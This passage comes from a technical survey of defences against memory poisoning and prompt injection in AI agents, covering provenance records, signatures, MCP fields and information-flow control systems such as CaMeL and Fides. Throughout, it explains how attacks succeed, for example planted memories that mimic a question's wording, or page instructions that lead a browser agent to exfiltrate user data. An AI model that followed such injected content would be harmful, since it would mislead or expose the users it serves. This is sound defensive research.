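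Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be even harder in a real hospital, where the memory would hold far more records. But they tested only one pair of patients and six starting memories, and a much larger memory doesn't always protect an agent. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added false memories to LongMemEval, a test of how well an agent recalls facts from long chat histories. When 1.2% of the memories were false, the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

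These attackers knew which questions the agent would get, and each false memory imitated the wording of a question. For example, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the attackers added conversations in which the assistant gave the number as 15. True memories therefore protect the agent by matching the question better than the false ones do, and their total number matters less.

### Why screening misses false facts

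Karunanidhi develops Aegis, the memory system in this experiment, which screens text in four stages before saving it as a memory. In a separate test, the screen caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. In this experiment, it refused none of the 360 false memories. A sentence about 15 playlists looks no more suspicious than one about 20, so tuning would not let a screen tell from the text alone which is true.

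Screening memories can still be useful, but Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, argues that no fixed rule can guarantee protection if it accepts or rejects a memory based only on its content and the question. The argument assumes that an attacker can always find fluent text close enough to the question. The attacker can then add a false claim to that text and still pass the rule.

Prompt injection detectors show the same weakness. PromptArmor, the best one Dash and colleagues tried, caught 84.4% of poisoning attempts with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those without. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

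A consistency check has more evidence to use, because it can compare a new claim with older memories. This may explain why it did so well against single false records in the tests by Gao and colleagues. But it can't make that comparison when no older memory covers the subject, and an honest change of address contradicts the old memory just as a forged one does.

Other systems have a model score how trustworthy each candidate memory is. Sunil and colleagues tried this with two models. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent stored nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 the highest possible score. Filtering by score at retrieval therefore couldn't separate the poisoned memories from the legitimate ones.

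Torres and colleagues combine a model's ratings with fixed formulas in a defence called AM-Sentry. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, a model rates each candidate from 0 to 1 for usefulness (u), reliability (r), type (t) and origin (o). The software then calculates:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

The software saves a memory if its usefulness score U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability score V is below 0.6. An instruction has a type value of 1, so an instruction from an untrusted email, with an origin value of 0.2, gets V = 0.8 and the software rejects it.

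The formula is much weaker against false facts. The researchers' example of an attack is an email that falsely claims a colleague's address has changed. Contact information has a type value of 0.1, so the email gets V = 0.08 even if it comes from an untrusted sender. If the model rates the new address as essential, U is at least 0.6 and the software saves it. For a plain fact, t is 0, so V is 0 whatever its origin. The strictest level partly addresses this by checking whether a memory could change the agent's behaviour, and AM-Sentry can also screen memories again at retrieval. Torres and colleagues report that the full system sharply reduces successful attacks.

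### Where ranking by source fails

If the software can't recognise a false memory when saving it, it can still favour trusted sources when retrieving. Aegis labels each memory by the channel it came through. What the user writes counts as trusted, while web pages and tool responses count as untrusted. It then ranks memories by a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_p × trust

Here similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. A trusted memory outranks an untrusted one as long as the untrusted one's lead in similarity is smaller than:

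w_p × (difference in trust) / w_s

With Aegis's default weights, this margin was 0.175. The false memories had gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the questions, so they still ranked highest. Karunanidhi found no significant difference between this setting and no defence.

Raising the weight on trust helped, but it had the serious side effect of keeping out most untrusted memories in practice. Untrusted memories now lost 0.245 points, while similarity could add at most 0.45. To outrank a trusted memory, an untrusted one therefore had to lead it by about 0.54 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

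Whether this matters depends on where the true answers come from. Karunanidhi tested a collection in which most of the untrusted memories were harmless, and the new weight raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. In another collection, where the true answers had come through untrusted channels, the agent retrieved none of the memories it needed for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. An agent that learned a flight's departure time from the airline's website would likewise fail to retrieve it.

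In these tests, any weight large enough to stop the attacker also shut out legitimate information from the web. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built this. If an agent retrieved ten memories and at most three could be untrusted, the flight time could still get through. A false one could too, so the agent would need to see which memories were untrusted.

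### Signatures, lineage and origin

Sharma's system, SMSR, signs each memory when the agent saves it. The signature is a code that the software computes from the content, the session and the time, using a secret key. At retrieval, the software ignores any memory without a valid signature. This stopped every attack that involved writing directly into the database; 93% to 100% of those attacks had succeeded before.

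A valid signature shows that a memory went through the agent's normal saving process and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the content is true, because if the agent reads a false claim on a web page and saves it, the software signs that too.

For such cases, SMSR has a second defence based on random sampling. The software retrieves 20 memories and draws 5 at random. The model answers from those 5, and a second model judges the answer. The software does this five times and goes with the majority verdict. If one of the 20 memories is poisoned, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The attacker needs it in at least three of the five draws, which has a 10.4% chance of happening. In 450 trials, 8.0% of attacks succeeded.

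The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds memories. The same formula gives an upper limit on the attacker's success of 40% with two poisoned memories among the 20 and 68% with three, the number Karunanidhi's attack planted for each question. The judge also has to recognise a malicious answer, which is difficult when the answer is a plausible false fact. With both defences on, the agent answered 85% of ordinary questions usefully, compared with 90% with signatures alone, and each question needed five answers instead of one.

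A system called MemLineage takes another approach, *lineage tracking*. It records which earlier items each memory came from, so that a summary of an untrusted page can inherit the page's label. This addresses the loss in the ticket example, as long as the software records every step in the chain and classifies each one correctly.

According to Karunanidhi, Louck (2026) argues that an attacker can also get around lineage by making the recorded history show an untrusted claim as trustworthy. The agent's own summary may count as a new, trusted source, a trusted tool may repeat the attacker's words, or the attacker may plant several statements that seem to confirm each other.

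Louck proposes instead that the software decide how much authority a piece of content has when it first arrives, based on where it came from. After that, only corroboration can raise its authority, however often the content is summarized or repeated. Karunanidhi reports that Louck gave a computer-checked proof that the method is sound under its assumptions, and that it stopped every attack in Louck's tests without blocking legitimate use.

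Under this rule, the sentence "Fare $500, fee included" would keep the low authority of a seller's claim through every summary. The agent could use the sentence to find the ticket but would have to check the fee with the airline before relying on it. The rule wouldn't have helped Nakayashiki's agents, because the outdated ban came from the company's own archive.

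## What to record with each observation

When an observation arrives, before any summary drops the details, software can save the facts needed to judge whether the observation is current, complete and genuine. The eight fields below draw on research systems, technical specifications and failures that researchers have measured. They are not a standard, and nobody has tested them together.

| Field | What the software records | Error it exposes | What it can't show |
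|---|---|---|---|
| Source and channel | The address, file or tool, and whether the content came as page structure, a screenshot, a tool response or a memory | An old note used as a fresh reading | Whether the source is right |
| Account and permissions | The account, its access rights and its region | "No invoices" from an account that can't open them | What the service hid from that account |
| Time and version | When the software read the source, and the source's version or a hash of its contents | A stale value | Whether the source has changed since, or sent an old saved copy |
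| Part requested and part returned | For example, all invoices requested, page 1 of 4 returned | "None exist", based on part of a list | Limits that the service doesn't report |
| Truncation and errors | Whether any program cut the text, and any error code | A cut or failed response read as a full one | Failures that look like success |
| Possible writers of each field | Who is able to write the price, the description and so on | A seller's text that imitates the site's price | Whether the writer told the truth |
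| Transformations and parent records | Each filter, summary or calculation, and the records that went into it | A summary that dropped a condition | Whether a model's summary is accurate |
| Live or test environment | Whether actions affect real systems, according to whoever set up the environment | A real purchase that the agent takes for a rehearsal | A mistake in the set-up |

Some values will be missing. For example, a screenshot has no version number, and a service may not report how many results it left out. The software should write "unknown" for these values, because another program might read a blank as "no". The research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* records its own limits this way. It normally saves a hash of every file the agent reads or writes. For a file above 512 MB, it saves only the size and modification time, and marks the file as not hashed. If one step touches more than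 200 files, it drops the extra links but records how many it dropped. It later lists each file as current, stale or unverified, and doesn't accept an unchanged size and modification time as proof that a file is the same.

The agent can't reliably fill in the live-or-test field from what it observes, because a good test site imitates a real one and an attacker can write "this is a test" on a real page. The operator therefore has to set the value in the software's configuration. Operators can also get it wrong. For example, if a test environment has an unintended internet connection, the field will read "test" while the agent's requests reach real companies. Software can catch some of these mistakes by comparing every address the agent contacts with a list of the test's own servers.

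### Two records of the same fare

Suppose the user will pay at most $600 in total, and the agent has two observations that both give a fare of $500. One is a screenshot of the listing taken a few seconds ago. The other is the note "Fare $500, fee included", which the agent saved three weeks ago.

| Field | Screenshot | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Source and channel | The listing on the travel site, as a browser screenshot | The agent's memory, originally from the page structure of the same listing |
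| Account and permissions | User's account, Britain | Signed out, United States |
| Time and version | Read 6 October, 14:02:10; version unknown | Read 15 September, saved 17 September; version unknown |
| Part requested and part returned | Visible part requested; top 900 of 2,900 pixels returned | Whole listing requested; note covers one sentence of it |
| Truncation and errors | None | None |
| Possible writers | Travel site, because the price's position matches the site's own price field (inferred) | Seller, who wrote the description |
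| Transformations and parent records | Model read the price from the image | Model summarised the listing; parent is the record of 15 September |
| Live or test environment | Live | Live |

With the screenshot, the agent only needs to find the fee. It can keep the $500 fare, scroll down to the list of fees, and buy if the fee is at most $100.

The memory gives the agent no current evidence of the fare or the fee. The recorded fare is three weeks old and may have applied only to signed-out visitors in the United States, and only the seller has claimed that it includes the fee. The agent can use the memory to find the listing again, but it has to read the current fare and fee before it buys.

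Without these records, the memory would look like the better evidence, because it appears to settle the question of the fee.

The match between the price on the screen and the site's price field is marked "inferred" because the software captured the screenshot and the page structure at slightly different moments. If the page changed in between, the match could be wrong.

### Rules for derived claims

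Agents often combine observations into a new claim, such as a total price. Suppose a claim c depends on n records, and each record i has an integrity level I, an observation time t and a scope S. A higher integrity level means that fewer untrusted people could have influenced the value. The claim then gets:

I(c) = min(I₁, …, Iₙ)

t(c) = min(t₁, …, tₙ)

S(c) ⊆ S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

A derived claim takes the lowest integrity and the oldest observation time among its inputs, and it covers nothing that they didn't cover.

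Suppose the agent adds today's fare of $500 to the remembered claim that the fee is included. The $500 total is then only as trustworthy as the seller, and its date is 15 September. If the agent instead reads a $45 fee from the site's own list at 14:03, the total is $545, with the site's integrity level and a time of 14:02.

Under the scope rule, an agent that finds no unpaid invoices on page 1 of 4 can save "no unpaid invoices on page 1 of 4" but not "no unpaid invoices". If it reads all four pages and still finds none, it can save "no unpaid invoices among those this account can open". A claim that something exists needs less evidence, since one unpaid invoice on page 1 is enough to show that the customer owes money.

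An agent can read every page of a list and still miss an item. Suppose the list shows ten invoices per page, and someone deletes one from page 1 after the agent has read that page but before it reads page 2. The eleventh invoice moves up to page 1, and the agent never sees it. The formula therefore gives only an upper limit on the scope. To claim all four pages, the software must also confirm that the list's version stayed the same throughout the reading.

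The integrity rule applies when a claim needs all of its inputs. If the airline's booking record also shows that the fare includes the fee, the software can derive the total from that record alone, and the seller's claim keeps its low level.

A derived claim can also stop being valid when the page changes. In *Before Acting, Change the State*, a component called Veer saves facts it may need later as "verified findings", each with the claim, the supporting evidence, the source address and a *dependency scope*. A finding can become stale when the part of the site it came from, or the page state it relied on, changes. Concord does something similar with file versions. Veer also keeps stored findings separate from the current page content and never treats them as permission to act.

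The paper tested Veer on 88 shopping, news, music and health tasks with deceptive page elements, such as a preselected extra. The agent completed 85.2% of the tasks without falling for the deception when it had the stored evidence and 77.3% when it didn't, a difference of seven tasks. The version without stored evidence also lacked the history of earlier actions and page changes, so the test doesn't show how much the findings themselves contributed.

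### Observed, inferred and declared links

The field for parent records is only useful if its links are right, and software can be more certain of some links than of others. *K-Dense BYOK* gives every link between a step and a file one of three labels:

- **Observed:** The agent used a tool that names the file, such as one for reading or editing. The software also uses this label when it compares the working folder before and after a command and finds a change that only that command could have made.
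- **Inferred:** The folder changed, but another step ran at about the same time and could have caused the change.
- **Declared:** The model stated that the link exists. The software never upgrades this label.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, makes a similar distinction. It calls a link *instrumented* if the agent's software recorded it directly, and *inferred* if a person or a model worked it out afterwards. Its "inferred" is broader than K-Dense's because it includes judgments about meaning, such as whether a listing supports a claim about the fee.

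This exposes a problem with the rules for derived claims. Software can record everything in the model's context, but it can't detect which items the model relied on. To find out whether a purchase depended on the old note, a researcher would have to rerun the agent without the note and see whether it still bought the ticket. Even then, the result would show only whether the note influenced the purchase, and Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

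When the model writes a claim, the software could list everything in the context as a parent. This is safe, but a single customer review in the context then lowers every later claim to the review's integrity level. This is much like the strict data-flow tracking that blocked so many ordinary tasks. The software could instead list only the items the model cites, but a model may cite a passage it didn't use or leave out one it did.

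When ordinary code calculates a value, its inputs are known. For example, if a program reads the fare and the fee from the site's own fields and adds them, the total comes from exactly those two values. The software should therefore use code for values such as prices, dates and recipients where possible, and label the model's summaries as less certain.

### Why software outside the model should hold the record

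A model that wrote its own records would repeat its mistakes in them, and it could copy an attacker's forged tags. The K-Dense assistant therefore keeps two separate records. The agent writes its hypotheses, methods and conclusions in the *notebook*. The surrounding software writes the *provenance log*, which has one line for each action, listing the tool, its inputs, the time, the model and the files involved. The agent has no tool for writing to the log.

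Each notebook entry can cite files, and the log holds their hashes. Suppose the agent writes a conclusion about a chart, then fixes a bug and redraws it. The entry still points to the same file name, but the file's hash has changed, so the software marks the citation as stale. If the agent had recorded only the file's name, a reader might assume the conclusion described the new chart.

The agent isn't fully separated from the log. It has no tool for writing to the log, but it can run commands with all of the researcher's permissions, so it could still change the file. A stricter design would run the recorder under a separate account and keep the log in a file that the agent's commands can't write to.

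The log also omits software library versions and work on rented remote computers. If a file changes but keeps its size and modification time, the recorder misses the change. When the assistant passes work to a helper agent, the recorder hashes the helper's files only after collecting them, so a matching hash later shows that they haven't changed since collection, but they could have changed before it.

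The paper's authors all work for K-Dense, which sells a hosted research service. Their evaluation scored the files the assistant delivered. It didn't test the log, so it doesn't measure how often the observed and inferred links are right.

### PROV and the execution graph

The PROV vocabulary has terms for recording where a value came from, marking one version as a revision of another, and marking something as invalidated. Invalidation in PROV means that a thing has ceased to exist, but an outdated note about a fare still exists, and the agent can still retrieve it.

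Wang and colleagues propose redefining invalidation to mean that a record remains stored but nobody should rely on it. They describe an agent's run as a graph with nine kinds of link. Three come from PROV with little change: a step used something, a step generated something, and one item derives from another. Four, including invalidation, are narrower versions of PROV terms. The last two, *support* and *contradict*, have no counterpart in PROV because they compare what two items claim instead of how they arose.

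For the ticket, the graph could show that the note led to the purchase and that the airline's current price contradicts the note. A plain log would show only that the agent read the note before it bought the ticket. Wang and colleagues don't link two steps just because one came first, since a step can follow another without depending on it.

A review of 71 works found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of links. The reviewers started from 15 works they chose themselves and followed citations from there, so they may have missed relevant work.

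### What the Model Context Protocol records

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which databases, booking services and other programs offer tools to AI agents. Many agents receive their tool responses in this format. The table compares the eight fields with those in the July 2026 version of the specification, using Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) for the fields and *Key Changes* (2026) for the changes.

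| Field | What MCP provides for a tool response |
|---|---|
| Source and channel | The server should identify itself, but two servers can have the same name |
| Account and permissions | No field in the response |
| Time and version | An optional modification date on each piece of content |
| Part requested and part returned | The request holds the arguments; no standard field for the part returned |
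| Truncation and errors | `isError` for a failed call; no field for cut text |
| Possible writers | No field |
| Transformations and parent records | Optional identifiers that connect related requests across systems |
| Live or test environment | No field |

Every result now has a `resultType` field, which is easy to misread. Its usual value, `complete`, means that the server has finished responding and needs no further input, not that it returned all the data. A search that returns 20 of 4,772 documents can correctly be marked `complete`.

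The July version also added a freshness hint called `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat a result as fresh. Servers must include it when they list their tools or return a stored resource, such as a file. The requirement doesn't cover ordinary tool calls, so an agent gets the hint if it reads a table of fares as a resource, but not if it fetches the same table by calling a tool. The hint may also be uninformative, because the official Python software sets it to 0 unless the developer chooses another value, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

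MCP also lets a server label its tools. The label `openWorldHint` indicates that a tool deals with outside systems, so its output may contain text from strangers. The label applies to the whole tool, so it can't separate the site's price from the seller's description. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March blog post about these labels, stresses that a dishonest server can give false labels. The post lists a draft by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels, and leaves open whether individual responses should have labels too. The changelog for the July version doesn't include that draft.

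A developer can already add the missing fields to a server's responses under a private name. This works when one company runs both the server and the agent, but other companies' agents will ignore a field they don't recognise. It is usually safer for the agent's own software to fill in what it can observe directly, such as the account it used and the time of the call.

### Proposals at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals can submit proposals called Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months at most. A draft is not a standard, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress.

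*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) proposes a record that links what an agent did, whether it had permission, and why it believed it should act. A log might correctly show that an agent made an authorised payment but omit that the reason for the payment came from an untrusted tool response. The proposed record would refer to the agent's memory at the time of the payment, where each entry has a source category and is marked if quarantined.

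The action record contains references and hashes, not the memories themselves. Rampalli warns that a reference proves nothing until someone follows it. For example, the record can include a claim that no quarantined memory influenced the decision. A reader has to check this against the memory store, because the software that made the decision also wrote the claim.

Rampalli's draft is an individual proposal that relies on three other drafts, two of them also by Rampalli. It expires on 6 January 2027.

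### What signatures and hash chains prove

If the travel site signs its response, the agent's software can check that the site sent it and that nobody altered it on the way.

As with a signed memory, the fare can still be wrong. The site may have signed an old saved copy, or a response that includes the seller's false claim about the fee. In the second case, the signature shows only that the site passed on the seller's words. An attacker could also resend a genuine response from last week, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the signed text has to include something that differs for each response, such as the time or a code for that request. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes signatures for each MCP message with protection against such repeats. That version expired on 14 September 2026.

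A *hash chain* protects the order and contents of a whole log. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If someone changes record 5, h₅ and every hash after it change. But a person who controls the whole log can change record 5 and recalculate those hashes. They can also delete the last ten records, which leaves a shorter chain that passes every check.

Such changes can be detected only if someone else holds a copy of a later hash. Rampalli ranks records by this protection. A *standalone* record isn't in a chain, a *chained* one is, and an *anchored* one also has a publicly checkable receipt from an outside service. Agent systems seem to rarely offer such protection. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they reviewed didn't report protection against later changes.

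Even an anchored log shows only what the software wrote at the time. If the recorder's clock was set wrong or an attacker controlled the recorder, the chain will preserve the false entries unchanged.

### Storage and privacy

Stored observations, such as screenshots, can take up much more space than the records about them. If each record takes 1 kilobyte and each screenshot takes 500, then 10,000 observations produce 10 megabytes of records and 5 gigabytes of screenshots. Software can save space by keeping only a 32-byte hash of each screenshot, but nobody can recover the picture from the hash, so a reviewer couldn't check whether, say, a fee was visible. It makes sense to keep the full screenshot for a purchase and only the hash for routine steps.

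One record can cover a whole response, with extra entries for columns that different people can write to. A table with 100 rows and 10 columns has 1,000 values, but most of them share a source, a time and an account, so a separate record for each would be wasteful. The software can keep most of this information out of the agent's context, since the model may need only a short label, such as "three weeks old, from the seller".

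The records can reveal a lot about the user even without the content the agent read. A list of addresses with times might show that someone looked up a clinic and then a lawyer. Rampalli recommends that anyone who checks such records treat them as sensitive and discard them after the decision. Discarding them makes later investigations harder, because an investigator may need to know what the agent had read when it made a mistake.

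Hashes don't always hide the data they were computed from. If a record contains the hash of a whole-dollar fare of up to $2,000, anyone can calculate the hashes of all 2,000 possible fares and find the match. Combining the fare with a long random value, called a *salt*, before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret.

Hash chains also make it harder to delete personal data, because removing a record breaks the chain. The software can avoid this by keeping the data in a separate store and putting only its salted hash in the chain. If the user asks for deletion, the software erases the data and the salt. The chain still passes its checks, and the remaining hash no longer reveals what the agent read.

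## Using the records to decide whether an action may go ahead

Software that records where each value came from can refuse an action that depends on the wrong source. The established method is *information-flow control*, which gives every value a label and checks the labels before an action runs. Integrity labels show only who could have influenced a value, so its age and scope need separate checks.

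### Labels that combine when values do

Dorothy Denning set out the basis of the method in 1976. In her model, every value has a label, and information may move from one place to another only if the labels of the two places are in the right order. The labels form a *lattice*, which means any two have a combined label just strict enough to cover both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four users. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both. An integrity label lists the people who could have written the data, and when data is combined, so are the lists. If the same two groups can edit the documents, any of the four users could have influenced the combined text.

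An agent often needs only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. A value is untrusted if anything used to produce it is untrusted, and the software refuses a tool call if any input's label is below the minimum for that tool.

| Input to the payment | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pay Acme | The user's request | Trusted |
| Amount, $1,200 | The invoice in the email | Untrusted |
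| Account number | The invoice in the email | Untrusted |

The payment tool requires a trusted account number, so the software blocks the call. It doesn't have to detect an attack, and it would also block the call if the invoice were genuine. Having a model summarise the invoice first makes no difference, because the summary gets the same label as the invoice.

The agent can still pay Acme if it takes the account number from the company's own supplier list, which outsiders can't edit. The amount remains untrusted, so the company needs a separate rule for it, such as accepting anything up to the total on the purchase order. A person could also check and approve the account number, which raises its label. Security researchers call this step *endorsement*.

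### CaMeL: write the program before reading the email

Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. Going by the description that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give of it, CaMeL would handle the invoice like this:

1. The *privileged* model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in restricted Python that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and pays.
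2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the account number and amount in a fixed structure.
4. The interpreter attaches *capabilities* to each value, which record its sources and who may read it.
5. Before the payment, a policy written as a Python function inspects the call and the capabilities of its arguments, then allows or denies it.

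A command hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the finished program, and the policy is meant to catch a false account number. The design doesn't suit a request such as "do what this email asks", because the privileged model would have to read the email to write the program.

Later tests found that CaMeL was secure but slow, and that it failed most ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of ordinary tasks. Choi and colleagues measured a similar completion rate, 36.5%, for CaMeL's strict version. CaMeL also took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for Agent-Sentry. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to CaMeL's many stages, since CaMeL has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and call the quarantined model for untrusted text.

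### Fides: hide untrusted text from the planning model

An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading everything in its context. If software labels that context, one untrusted email makes every later tool call untrusted. Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping the email out of the context. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

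1. Fides fetches the emails, stores their untrusted text in variables, and shows the planning model only the variables' names.
2. The planning model has an isolated model without tools answer whether the emails contain a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer. The answer is untrusted, but a policy can accept it because it carries only one bit of information.
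4. The isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable's name. The software checks the policy and then fills in the details.

An attacker can't fit a command into a one-bit answer, but can still do serious damage by controlling the answer to "Is this invoice genuine?" A payment policy therefore shouldn't accept a one-bit answer to that question.

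Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The task figures below are averages of the results for AgentDojo's four environments.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
| Fides, no policies | 21 | 61% |
| Fides with policies | 0 | 50% |

Policies stopped the attacks in both designs. Hiding the text recovered some of the lost tasks, and using a stronger model recovered more. In the travel environment, Fides completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1. Both models are now old, so newer ones might do better.

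The researchers got these zeros under favourable conditions. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company has to work out which fields an attacker could write to. They also didn't count attacks that altered text, such as a summary, without changing the agent's actions. The tested version left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show how well those work.

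### Copied data and influence on a choice

A value can influence an action without appearing in it. Suppose an agent reads a user's medical results and books a cancer specialist only if a test is positive. The booking contains no text from the results, but anyone who sees it can guess that the test was positive.

The formal guarantee for Fides, called *explicit secrecy*, covers copied data but not leaks through an agent's choices. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this gap because an attacker can make such leaks efficient. Costa and colleagues accept it because the stricter guarantee would be too limiting. Once an agent had used a tool that may read private data, it could use hardly any tools whose effects outsiders can see.

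The same problem arises with integrity. If an email says "Please pay today, our bank is closing", the agent may pay early, using the correct account from the supplier list. Every argument in the payment call is trusted, but the email influenced the decision to pay. To catch this, the software has to label the decision as well as the arguments.

Labels then spread quickly, because the software has to assume that a model used everything in its context. Suppose each observation independently has a 10% chance of containing untrusted text. After n observations, the chance that the context contains no untrusted text is 0.9ⁿ, or about 12% after 20. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end result *label explosion*, where every value has every label and the labels no longer distinguish one value from another.

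One way to limit the spread is to give untrusted text to a helper agent with its own context. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the helper keeps its tools, but the software restricts them once the helper has read untrusted data. Another way is to estimate which inputs mattered. *Sightline* (2026) tested such a method on AgentDojo. The method removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven alternatives, and no attack got past an integrity policy.

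### Estimating influence after the fact

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which estimates influence from the log of a finished run. It works in four steps:

1. During the run, it records tool calls and memory operations in a graph. It saves source labels with each memory, so they survive into later sessions.
2. For each sensitive action, it finds the untrusted sources that could have reached it.
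3. It compares each source with the action's arguments, looking for a planted marker, shared wording or similar meaning.
4. If nothing matches, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a model whether the agent would still have acted. If the answer is no, it reports an influence.

The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, and in 200 of them untrusted content reached or influenced the action. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%. In ten of the 13 misses, the agent had reworded the content or reused it after a delay. In the other three, the content had changed the agent's choice but left little trace in the action's arguments. Most false alarms came from harmless cases in which the action and the source concerned the same topic.

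NeuroTaint's precision would be much lower if untrusted content rarely influenced actions. Suppose it influences 10 of 1,000 actions. At the same error rates, NeuroTaint would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 79 harmless actions, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. The share of false alarms may be lower in real use, because the benchmark deliberately includes difficult harmless cases.

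The fourth step can also miss sources that influenced the action, because NeuroTaint replaces only one source at a time. If two emails ask for the same payment, the agent might still pay when either one is replaced, and the test would then show no influence from either.

Cai and colleagues report a precision of 50.5% and a recall of 54.0% for Fides on the same scenarios. These figures are weak evidence of how well Fides protects an agent, because they used it as a detector that treats any path from a source to an action as a flow. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark for judging whether an action was unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same.

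NeuroTaint examines a run after it ends, so it can help explain a wrong payment but not prevent it. An exact label can block a wrong payment before it happens, but it also blocks legitimate ones.

### Carrying labels from Monday to Tuesday

An agent may save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps the invoice's label between those days. For each request, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Software then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if a tool would receive an input it shouldn't.

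SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description. On Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", the planning model receives only the description and adds a step to retrieve the invoice. The retrieved account number still has the "untrusted" label it got on Monday, so the software rejects the payment.

SPA also tracks which data influences a plan's choices. If a plan has the form "if the email says the invoice is due, pay it", everything after the condition inherits the email's label. So the software would reject the payment even if the account number came from the supplier list.

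Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits its tasks over several requests, using the small model gpt-5.4-nano.

| Test | Labels enforced | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | No | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single request | Yes | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | No | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests | Yes | 0.2% | 35.3% |

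Planning in advance provided nearly all the protection in this test. In the single-request test, enforcing labels stopped the last 4 successful attacks out of 949, but it also lowered the agent's task completion rate by 24 percentage points. The 0.2% in the last row includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

The test may understate what the labels add. Girrens and Wang say its attacks are a weak test of delayed memory poisoning. Only the labels would stop an invoice that contains a false account number but no hidden command. Girrens and Wang suggest three ways to recover some of the lost tasks: separate labels for each field, separate requirements for each argument, and endorsement after an explicit check.

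### Separating websites from each other

Browsers have long used a simpler rule, the *same-origin policy*, under which a script from one website can't freely read data from another. An agent in the browser can get around this separation because it uses the user's logins on every site and collects what it reads in one context.

The security company Trail of Bits showed the danger in several browsers that it doesn't name. In one attack, described in Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, instructions on an outside page led the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, read a name there and send it out in a web request. The company proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents:

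| Websites whose content is in the context | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | Only to that site |
| Several | None |

The last row is strict because nobody can tell which site influenced the model's next request. An agent that had compared fares on two travel sites could no longer buy from either. Trail of Bits gives no test results and says the idea needs more research. For now, it recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, which also keeps the agent out of the user's accounts.

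Keeping sites separate doesn't help when an attacker's text is on the same site as the data. In another of the company's attacks, a direct message on Instagram made the agent collect the user's contact names or parts of messages. The one-site rule would allow the agent to send these out through Instagram's own chat. A dishonest seller's listing can also be on the same site as the official price, so the agent still needs a label for each field.

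### Checking age and scope as well

An integrity label doesn't change as a value gets older. An airline's fare from three weeks ago still came from the airline, and so did the first of twelve pages of results. Both would pass every integrity check above. A value x should therefore pass three tests before an action uses it:

I(x) ≥ I_min

now − t(x) ≤ age limit

S_needed ⊆ S(x)

Here I is the integrity level, t is the time of the reading, and S is the scope. The requirements depend on the action. Opening a page has almost none, while a purchase may require a fare that was read only a few seconds earlier.

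The following procedure combines these tests with checks before and after the action. Researchers have tested some of its parts, but not the whole.

1. **List what the action depends on.** Include every argument and every fact behind the decision, such as "there is no booking fee".
2. **Look up the record of each item.** For an action with serious consequences, treat "unknown" as a failed check.
3. **Test integrity, age and scope.** If an item fails, get a better observation. If there is none, ask the user and show the values from the software's own records.
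4. **Read again if the action is costly or hard to undo.** Use the authoritative source, which is the system that determines the outcome. For a fare, this is the booking system that will charge the user.
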